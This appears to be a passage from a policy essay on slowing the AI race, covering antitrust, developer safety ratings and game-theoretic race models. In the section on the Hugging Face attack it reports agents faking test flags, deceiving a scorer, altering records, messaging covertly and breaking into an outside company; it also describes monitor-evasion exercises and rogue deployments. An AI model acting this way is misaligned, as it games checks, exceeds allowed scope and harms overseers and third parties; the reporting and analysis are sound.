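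They also disagree about what governments should limit. Amodei would have officials judge whether a model's safeguards have kept up with its abilities. Lifland agrees that the government should have the power to block models, but expects its decisions to be contested because the science of risk assessment is immature. He prefers to cap the computing power that companies can use for AI research, which would require inspectors to find and track chips rather than decide whether a model was safe.

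### Whether China would slow down

In early September, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent gave the most common reason for rejecting a slowdown. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, adding that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". Sacks made a similar argument after Amodei's September essay. Berkowitz agreed that nobody in China seemed to be having the same change of heart.

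On Carlsmith's numbers, Bessent would be right to race if China were certain to rush. But Bessent treats China's decision as fixed, when it may depend on what China expects the United States to do. Chinese leaders have less reason to consider slowing down if they hear American officials rule it out. At least a little cooperation is possible, since Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But a hotline is much easier to agree on and verify than a limit on research.

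An American slowdown might also slow China directly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American companies had less capable models, Chinese companies would have less to distill and less worth stealing. This effect would shrink as Chinese companies rely less on American progress and make more discoveries themselves.

Bessent's argument also works only if whoever wins the race can control what it has built. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares would say that a country that pulls ahead would just be the first to lose control. They would see China's refusal to stop as a reason to try harder for an agreement, because racing wouldn't save anyone.

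### Whether companies want protection from competition

Sacks suspected that the companies' sudden agreement was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Häggström also wants them to do this, but because he believes them about the danger. Both have noticed that it is convenient for a company to call for restraint that starts only when everyone else also holds back.

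In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals would all benefit Anthropic. Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public, and the proposals would require rivals to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose large fines. Karpf expects evaluators to apply for jobs at the company if they earn a fifth as much as the employees around them, and to depend on the company if it pays them well.

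Amodei's November outline would address part of this by giving evaluators a legal right to be at the company. They could still be underpaid or dependent on the company's money, so Congress would need to decide who pays them.

Two of Amodei's other conditions are that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that obeying the federal law shouldn't shield a company from liability. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both, though he criticizes much of the essay. These conditions are hard to explain as protection for Anthropic, because a company trying to escape regulation would usually ask for the opposite. But the federal bill Anthropic drafted in October would have made it harder to block a dangerous model than safety advocates wanted. Congress has good reason to take the companies' warnings seriously and still write the law without the companies' involvement.

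### Antitrust law

Rivals that agree to slow down may also be breaking the law. As Lawfare explains, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, and judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A joint pause is a hard case because it looks like a cartel's decision to produce less, even if its purpose is to prevent a disaster.

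Companies have little official advice on collaborating with competitors. Federal agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and have since been preparing a replacement, according to the American Action Forum. The uncertainty matters because some promises to slow down depend on what rivals do. Lawfare reports that one leading company has said it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. If several companies said this and then all stopped, a court might have to decide whether they had made an agreement.

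Developers that coordinate to slow down risk being sued. On September 21, nine days after Amodei's essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) described a case accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming their paying subscribers.

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability so that they could slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

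Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but the two requests are compatible. An exemption would let willing companies slow down before Congress acts, and regulation would bind the unwilling ones. The exemption's breadth is harder to defend, because companies that can lawfully discuss how fast to release models might also find it easier to coordinate prices or salaries. It would need to be narrow and let the government see what the companies had agreed.

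Companies may not need a change in the law to work together on safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller argues that existing law gives them several ways to do so, with varying degrees of protection and oversight. Lawyers haven't settled the matter, and in November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether existing law was enough.

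Antitrust law is a bigger obstacle to the voluntary coordination Amodei described in September than to the legislation he proposed in November, because companies can each obey a legal waiting period without agreeing on anything with their rivals. Antitrust law also doesn't prevent a single company from slowing down on its own.

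## How much do developers differ in safety?

The case for favoring one developer over another depends on how much they differ in risk. The earlier worked example used an invented gap of 30 percentage points. If the real gap is 2 points, or if outsiders often mistake the riskier developer for the safer one, there is little reason to favor either.

A developer can be safer than its rivals in several ways. It may take more care, for example by testing its models thoroughly and letting someone other than the chief executive stop a release. Its models may behave better, or it may have better intentions for the power AGI would give it. A developer that is safer in one of these ways isn't always safer in the others. Outsiders know a fair amount about how much care developers take, less about how their models behave, and very little about their intentions.

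### The AI Safety Index

The best-known rating of developers' care is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that organized a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. For the latest edition (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. They used public documents and a survey of the companies, with evidence up to June 3, and the institute averaged their grades.

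| Developer | Overall grade and score | Current harms | Governance | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C- | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D- | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | C- | F | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | C- | D- | F | No |
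| xAI | F (0.65) | F | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | No |

An A is worth 4 points. The existential safety grade covers a company's preparations for severe failures, such as losing control of its AI. This was the industry's weakest domain, and panelists judged even the constructive efforts "entirely inadequate".

The panel gave concrete reasons for the large difference between the top three and the bottom three. It found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, or any procedure for taking dangerous test results into account when deciding whether to release a model. Mistral's leaders play down the risks of frontier AI and have described no strategy for controlling it. The top three have published detailed safety frameworks, but these also have gaps. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear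 who at Google DeepMind could halt a release if the executives wanted to go ahead.

Two Chinese developers, Z.ai and Alibaba, scored above the American xAI and the French Mistral, so the grades don't divide neatly by country. But the Future of Life Institute says the Chinese ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety.

### Problems with the scoring

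Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the panel's grades rest largely on public policies, research and company disclosures, and that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey. Those four companies also took the last four places. We can't tell from the grades whether careless companies tend to ignore surveys or whether these four lost points by not reporting precautions they actually take.

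Openness also affects the scores directly. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, compared with four for existential safety. The overall scores look roughly like a simple average of the six domains, and if they are, a company can raise its overall score as much by publishing more as by preparing better for a loss of control.

Small differences in score mean little. The institute keeps each panelist's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the 0.38-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is more than ordinary disagreement among the seven panelists. The two companies got the same grade on existential safety, the domain most relevant to worries about AGI. Rankings also change quickly. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh between the December 2025 edition, which Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short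 of Public Commitments*, and the July 2026 edition.

The institute's past campaigning for a pause is a weaker objection. It might lead the institute to choose strict graders, but they would probably lower every developer's marks without changing the order much.

A more basic limit of the scores is that good procedures don't guarantee well-behaved models. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, the scores "are not certifications" of how safely individual models perform. OpenAI placed first in risk assessment, partly for its broad set of tests. But five weeks after the panel's evidence cutoff, OpenAI's agents began the most serious known incident of the year.

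### Testing the models themselves

Comparing models ought to be easier than comparing companies, since anyone can give every model the same test. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a rating of 56 models on December 1. The rating combines five evaluations of whether a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones on similar subjects. One of the five also tries common tricks for getting around a refusal.

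This mainly measures resistance to misuse. A model could refuse every request for help with a weapon and still deceive its developer. The comparison between companies is also uneven, because Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without any safety filters. That is a sensible way to find out what a determined criminal could do with each model, but a company's higher score may then come from its filters rather than from a better-behaved model.

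How models behave when they work for long periods with little supervision matters more for AGI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, agents at all four companies had all three for "minimal" rogue deployments.

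Of the public comparisons, this one comes closest to the danger that people who favor a careful developer have in mind, and its main finding was the same for every company. But a yes-or-no answer can miss large differences in degree. It might be much harder for an agent to stay hidden at one company than at another.

Models from the same company can also differ greatly, as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did when OpenAI tested whether they would exceed their permitted scope. The next release could therefore make a ranking of developers by their models' behavior out of date.

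### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to attack software through a particular flaw and prove its success by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. Some tasks were accidentally impossible.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all installed software from the same internal store, where they could see traces of one another's activity. One agent with an impossible task began leaving messages there by creating folders. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

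Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could fake success on any task. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify any agent that had cheated, so they tried to deceive the scorer, replace the target programs and alter their own records. Some gave up their chance of passing to gather information for the rest. In about 7% of the records the investigators examined, agents had disguised at least one command as another, though only in small trials.

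The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, one agent found Hugging Face login details and later designed a malicious upload that made the company's server return unrelated files. Hundreds of other agents used the method within hours. About 700 agents joined the attack, most often to learn how the scorer worked. Agents joined even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

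The incident is strong evidence of poor containment at OpenAI. The company also had earlier warning signs, because its agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May. Most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI called "highly persistent", and only about 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests of OpenAI's public models could not have shown how the internal model would behave.

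The Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence that OpenAI is more dangerous than its rivals. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks note in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (2026) that agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI had hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments. Amodei called the incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere similar but less severe, and told every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI labs can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside their test environments.

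The investigators couldn't determine how careless OpenAI had been. They spent six days at the company and read records that outsiders almost never see. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine and excluded its safeguards, its own inquiry and a later breach of its own systems. In Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Peter Wildeford says the public would be furious if a plane manufacturer limited a crash investigation this way.

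### Why the most open developer can look worst

By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Totals like this are a poor basis for ranking developers because they depend on how many incidents occur, what share the company notices and what share it publishes.

Suppose one developer has 40 incidents, notices half of them and publishes all of those, so the public hears of 20. Another has 100 incidents, notices a fifth of them and publishes a quarter of those, so the public hears of five. The second developer has two and a half times as many incidents but looks four times as safe. A fair comparison would also have to account for how many agents each developer runs and for how long, because a developer running ten times as many would have more incidents even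 with the same safeguards.

METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. An OpenAI employee told Time that related incidents "have been happening for a while", according to a US senator's letter to OpenAI published by Capitol Releases (2026). The Hugging Face attack was harder to keep quiet than most incidents because it had a victim outside OpenAI.

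Openness raises a developer's grade in the AI Safety Index, but it also gives critics more failures to cite. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found some of the revelations in Anthropic's 186-page August risk report alarming, but thought somewhat better of the company for publishing them, assuming it hadn't left out the worst. Outsiders can't check that assumption by reading the report.

Treating every disclosure as proof of carelessness would also teach companies to disclose less. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. So even an independent account of an incident may be a little gentler than it would be if the company had to let investigators in.

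### Embedded evaluators

In September, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside a company and could look for incidents it has missed or kept to itself. If the same evaluators worked in several companies and asked the same questions, they could also compare the companies, which is the proposal's main attraction.

Anthropic began its arrangement with METR in October. A METR team now has access similar to an employee's and will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

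The first results came on November 5. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because people fear recursive self-improvement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they may already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Anthropic let METR publish this judgment, which outsiders could not have reached from the published risk report alone.

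METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. Anyone worried about race dynamics should share this concern, but the redactions mean the public still has to trust that METR weighed much of the evidence well.

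METR's access to OpenAI has been narrower. In addition to the Hugging Face inquiry, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. According to METR, one of its employees had also found several new weaknesses in a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March. These results don't show which company's monitoring is worse, since the exercises took place seven months apart and tested different systems.

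Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that its building also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

The last point seems the most serious. METR doesn't take payment from OpenAI for work like the Hugging Face inquiry, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for that inquiry, and it recently raised commitments of around $71 million. It can therefore risk displeasing a company, but it can't force one to grant access, and the companies with the most to hide have the least reason to invite evaluators. Congress has also had trouble getting cooperation. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing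 Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Sam Altman declined a Senate subcommittee's invitation to testify about AI agents in September. A regulator that could compel every developer to hand over the same evidence would make comparisons much fairer.

### Intentions

Nobody has yet held the power that AGI might bring, so outsiders can only look at how developers use the power they have now. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually abandoned earlier bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, even though the US defense secretary sanctioned it for them. Its willingness to accept the sanction is better evidence of its intentions than a mission statement.

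The AI Safety Index panel gave Anthropic its highest grade but criticized the company's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 girls. Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, writes that Amodei conceded he didn't know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but maintained that even such a use wouldn't cross the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. A developer that doesn't know how a customer is using its models can't ensure that the customer shares its intentions.

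### From grades to the risk of catastrophe

The evidence supports a rough ranking by care. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take visibly more precautions than Meta, and Meta takes more than xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral. Anthropic probably ranks first, but its lead over OpenAI is small and depends partly on how much one values openness. There isn't enough evidence to rank developers by how their most capable internal models behave, or by what they would do with AGI.

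Even a correct ranking of developers by care wouldn't show how much their risks differ. Suppose that keeping a superintelligence under control takes ten precautions, and that one company has five of them while another has two. If each precaution takes 5 points off a 50% risk of catastrophe, the companies' risks are 25% and 40%, and it matters a great deal which company is first. If control fails unless all ten are in place, both risks are 50%, whichever company is first. Each company would get the same safety grade in either case. People who think no developer is careful enough believe the world is closer to the second case, and the panel's low marks for existential safety fit that view without proving it.

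The best-supported differences in safety are between the three leading companies and companies that are less likely to build AGI first. Someone deciding whether to help Anthropic beat OpenAI or Google needs to know how those three differ from each other, but the public evidence on that is so thin that the decision rests mostly on how they personally judge the people in charge.

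## Does competition make developers less careful?

It is hard to tell from public evidence which of the three leading developers is safest, but their characters may matter less than competitive pressure. A company that would test a model for six months if it had no rivals might test it for three weeks if two were close behind. In that case, a longer lead or a less bitter rivalry could make AGI safer even if the same people stayed in charge.

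Researchers have mostly studied this with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models show which assumptions lead to which conclusions, but they can't show how real companies behave.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's *s* is also the chance that its AI is safe. If it wins with a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

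A safe win is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity toward its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower has to go just below *s* − *d* to win. Its AI would then be safe with a probability of about *s* − *d*, so that is what winning is worth to it. Losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader's AI is safe times the value the follower places on the leader's success. The follower therefore gains nothing by undercutting the leader as long as:

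*s* − *d* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*)

This simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, or total safety if *d*/*e* is more than 1. This is also the paper's result.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.25 without giving the follower a reason to overtake it. That means a 75% chance of disaster. To catch up, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.05. It values a rival's safe success at 0.2 of its own, so a 5% chance of winning safely is worth the same to it as a 25% chance that the leader does, and it gains nothing by catching up. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning would be worth almost 0.3 to it and losing only 0.1, so it would cut its precautions and win.

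Doubling the lead to 0.4 raises the leader's safety from 0.25 to 0.5, and so does halving the enmity to 0.4. In this model, slowing a rival and building trust can therefore substitute for each other, but each also makes the other more effective. Doing both raises safety to 1, a gain three times as large as from either alone. In the earlier worked example, by contrast, slowing the less careful developer made improving that developer less valuable.

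A measure that slows a rival may also make it more hostile. If a restriction doubled both the lead and the hostility, the leader would be no safer than before. This concern applies to export controls, which lengthen the American lead but have already prompted China to threaten countermeasures.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same level of enmity, but the calculation above uses only the follower's. Even a leader with kind intentions has to cut precautions if the follower dreads its victory. So a careful leader could make itself safer by convincing its rivals that it would share the benefits of AGI. The paper suggests sharing technology, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims.

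### More teams and more information

When capabilities are publicly known, extra teams make the race more dangerous because they tend to shorten the lead, *d*. The number of teams doesn't itself appear in *s* = *d*/*e*. The paper draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, so the average gap between the top two is a third of µ with two teams and a sixth with five. A new team, such as Anthropic in 2021, affects the leader's safety only if it enters in first or second place.

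A high µ means that skill matters much more than risk-taking, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues also vary what the teams know. With an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| µ | Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
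| 5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

More teams mean more danger when every team knows all the capabilities. The same is true when no team knows any capabilities, even its own, unless capability matters so much that every team chooses total safety. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams increase the danger if capability matters little (low µ) but reduce it if capability matters a lot (high µ). At high µ, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

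Teams are safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risks. Knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own when µ and enmity are both low, but it is more dangerous when µ is high.

This seems to count against some forms of openness, such as publishing how far each company has progressed. But *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites later work by Emery-Xu and others in which revealing capabilities reduces risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Developers also can't go back to not knowing each other's progress when public rankings change every few weeks, though they can still hide their strongest internal models.

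Sharing the technology itself is different from revealing who has it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers an ideal form of open source in which every company publishes its capability findings at once. No company can then get ahead by hurrying, so all of them slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, two equally capable teams with any enmity take no precautions when both know they are level, because either could win the race by being slightly less careful than the other. Real companies that published everything would still differ in chips and staff, so they would probably fall somewhere between the two models.

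### Market structure

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In this model, if more companies share the same total resources, each spends a larger fraction on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

With enough competitors, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A company that dropped out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the paper's authors work, says this could explain why AI leaders warn about the technology while spending billions on it. It could also explain why they ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure on each of them to race.

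Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but the same threshold determines whether they also make it safer. Below the threshold they do, because companies spend part of the money on safety, but above it they make AGI more dangerous. In a market with few developers, restricting chips could therefore delay AGI but make it less safe, because developers would have less to spend on safety.

The Chicago model also gives more reason for hope than the Armstrong model about a company that slows down alone. If the company can convince its competitors that it will put more into safety and move more slowly, they should slow down too. In the Armstrong model, a leader that chooses more safety than its lead allows loses. This is partly because speed only improves a company's chance of being first in the Chicago model, whereas the highest score always wins in the Armstrong model. Leads that change hands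 within weeks look more like the Chicago model, but a company would still need a way to make its promise believable.

In Gan's model, each racing company gains the full benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger it adds. Three racing companies get through the dangerous period of rapid AI progress in 18 months. If a common rule limited the share of resources they put into research, it would take 69 months. The White House Accord doesn't slow the race in this model, because it audits safety but leaves each company with as much to gain from speed as before. The two durations are illustrative rather than forecasts, since they depend heavily on how Gan set up the model, but the criticism of the accord depends much less on them.

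### When helping the careful developer backfires

Jensen and colleagues study the price of computing power, using a model in which developers buy it and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and any developer, not just the winner, might cause a disaster.

Making computing power more expensive for everyone improves safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β, where α measures how quickly safety improves with the computing power devoted to it, β measures the same for performance, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. For example, if α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, doubling the computing power devoted to each cuts the odds of avoiding a disaster by about 29%. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling raises those odds by about 19%, so a chip shortage would make a disaster more likely.

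The results are more troubling for subsidies that favor one developer. A very large subsidy makes the recipient so dominant that it can stop worrying about competitors and spend heavily on safety, but a small one can make developers less careful. According to Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a slight advantage for one developer gives the others a reason to catch up by trading safety for performance.

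Helping a developer that is much more worried about safety than its competitors usually reduces the total risk, but helping one that is only somewhat more worried often increases it. The evidence best supports the view that Anthropic is somewhat more careful than OpenAI and Google, which puts it close to the second case.

The Armstrong model has no such danger zone, because every increase in the lead makes the leader safer. It assumes that the leader always wins and that nobody else's AI can do harm. Jensen and colleagues' version seems closer to the present situation, since agents from more than one company have already broken into other companies' systems. But its result depends on how it adds up the developers' risks and defines concern about safety, so it is a reason for caution about small advantages rather than evidence that they do harm.

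### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think developers can't slow down often call the race a prisoner's dilemma rather than the stag hunt that Joe Carlsmith describes. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would race whatever the other did, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show how either can be right. The three researchers, at the think tank RAND, imagine two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated program. Being first to AGI is worth *A* and being second is worth *B*. If only one country accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls from one half to *x*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, *c*, for the extra danger. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if:

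(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and *x* is 25%. If neither country accelerates, each can expect 6. A country that accelerates alone can expect 8, minus the loss from the danger. If that loss is 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and each can expect 5 instead of 6. If the loss is 3, a country that accelerates alone can expect only 5, so it does better to hold back as long as its rival does.

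Each country in this model accelerates if it expects the other to, however great the potential harm. One reason is that the model assumes a second accelerating country adds no danger. The researchers list this among the assumptions that future work could change. If a second reckless program does add danger, as seems likely, the case for holding back while the other country accelerates is stronger than it is in their model.

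*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post by a philosophy teacher, derives a stag hunt from a simpler model. If winning is worth *W*, doom is worth −*D* and no AGI is worth 0, building AGI alone is worse in expectation than nobody building it once the chance of doom exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). Someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good should hold back at any risk above 10%, provided the other side does too. This threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, because nobody loses if nobody builds. Abraham and colleagues assume that one country will certainly build AGI, so the gap between first and second place matters a great deal in their model.

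One commenter on the post doubted that real leaders would give so much weight to doom. A leader who expects superintelligence to cure aging may see winning as the difference between dying and living almost forever. Such a leader would accept a much larger risk. If winning is attractive enough and the risk looks small enough, both sides may prefer racing to a mutual pause.

The results of other models depend on whether one player's restraint reduces the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that it doesn't. Each player then faces the same risk of catastrophe whether or not it waits, so even an enormous catastrophe gives nobody a reason to wait. This assumption seems too pessimistic for two rivals, since each controls a large part of the total risk, but it is more plausible for the fifth or sixth company in a crowded race.

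*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) focuses on how much speed a country gains by taking risks. In its main case, a country that races has a safety level of 0.85, compared with 1 for a country that holds back. If two countries are tied and technology is fairly predictable (an uncertainty of 0.1 in the model's units), being the only one to race raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. With ten times the uncertainty, the chance rises only to 54%, a small gain for the safety lost.

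*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can adjust their speed continuously. They can agree to slow down more easily when safety research is faster, the danger is greater, or they are more patient. But under one simple assumption about how the danger grows, both companies may keep racing even if safety research moves almost as fast as AI.

RAND's researchers also disagree about whether repeated decisions help. Abraham and colleagues find that countries can sustain restraint if each can detect and punish cheating, AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, and steady development brings large benefits in the meantime. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a game in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. It finds that repetition, powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first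 strike all make their rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds existential risks that build up over time.

Dario Amodei's rivals quickly supported his call for slower development, which suggests a stag hunt more than a prisoner's dilemma. But they gave up nothing by agreeing, and a company that planned to keep racing would have had good reason to say the same.

### An experiment on falling behind

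These models rely on assumptions about how people respond to incentives. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people play such a game. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338.

Each participant played the head of a technology company competing against one other person. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. They earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

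A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all their points from the race, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had half that chance. Losers did not face this risk.

In the game, a small lead greatly raises a player's expected score. In a nine-round race at the 90% level, two players who always chose Safe would each expect 59 points. If one of them chose Unsafe just once, that player would expect about 99. But if both always chose Unsafe, each would expect only about 7.

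Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at the 90% level than at the 60% level, and that people's general appetite for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels. At the 10% level, which the researchers added later, participants chose it 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation higher than in either of the other groups.

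The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people copied their opponents. In the fullest analysis, when a player had just chosen Safe, their odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if their opponent had chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance of switching to about 65%. In the statistical model the researchers had specified in advance, the effect was weaker and just missed the usual threshold for significance.

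The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is much weaker. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind multiplied the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.3. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out the player's first choice. By contrast, the estimates suggest that players who had just chosen Unsafe were slightly more likely to choose it again if they were further ahead.

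Position is hard to interpret here because players could fall behind only by choosing Safe more often than their opponents. Everyone who was behind had therefore been playing against someone more reckless, and may have been reacting to their position or to their opponent's behavior. The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it can't show that competition itself made anyone less careful.

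### What a slowed developer might do

As the earlier worked example showed, slowing the less careful developer does no good if that developer takes enough extra risk to catch up. We can't tell from the experiment whether a real company would react that strongly, because none of the players fell behind through an outsider's interference. A better test would be to handicap some players at random and check whether they took more risks than the others.

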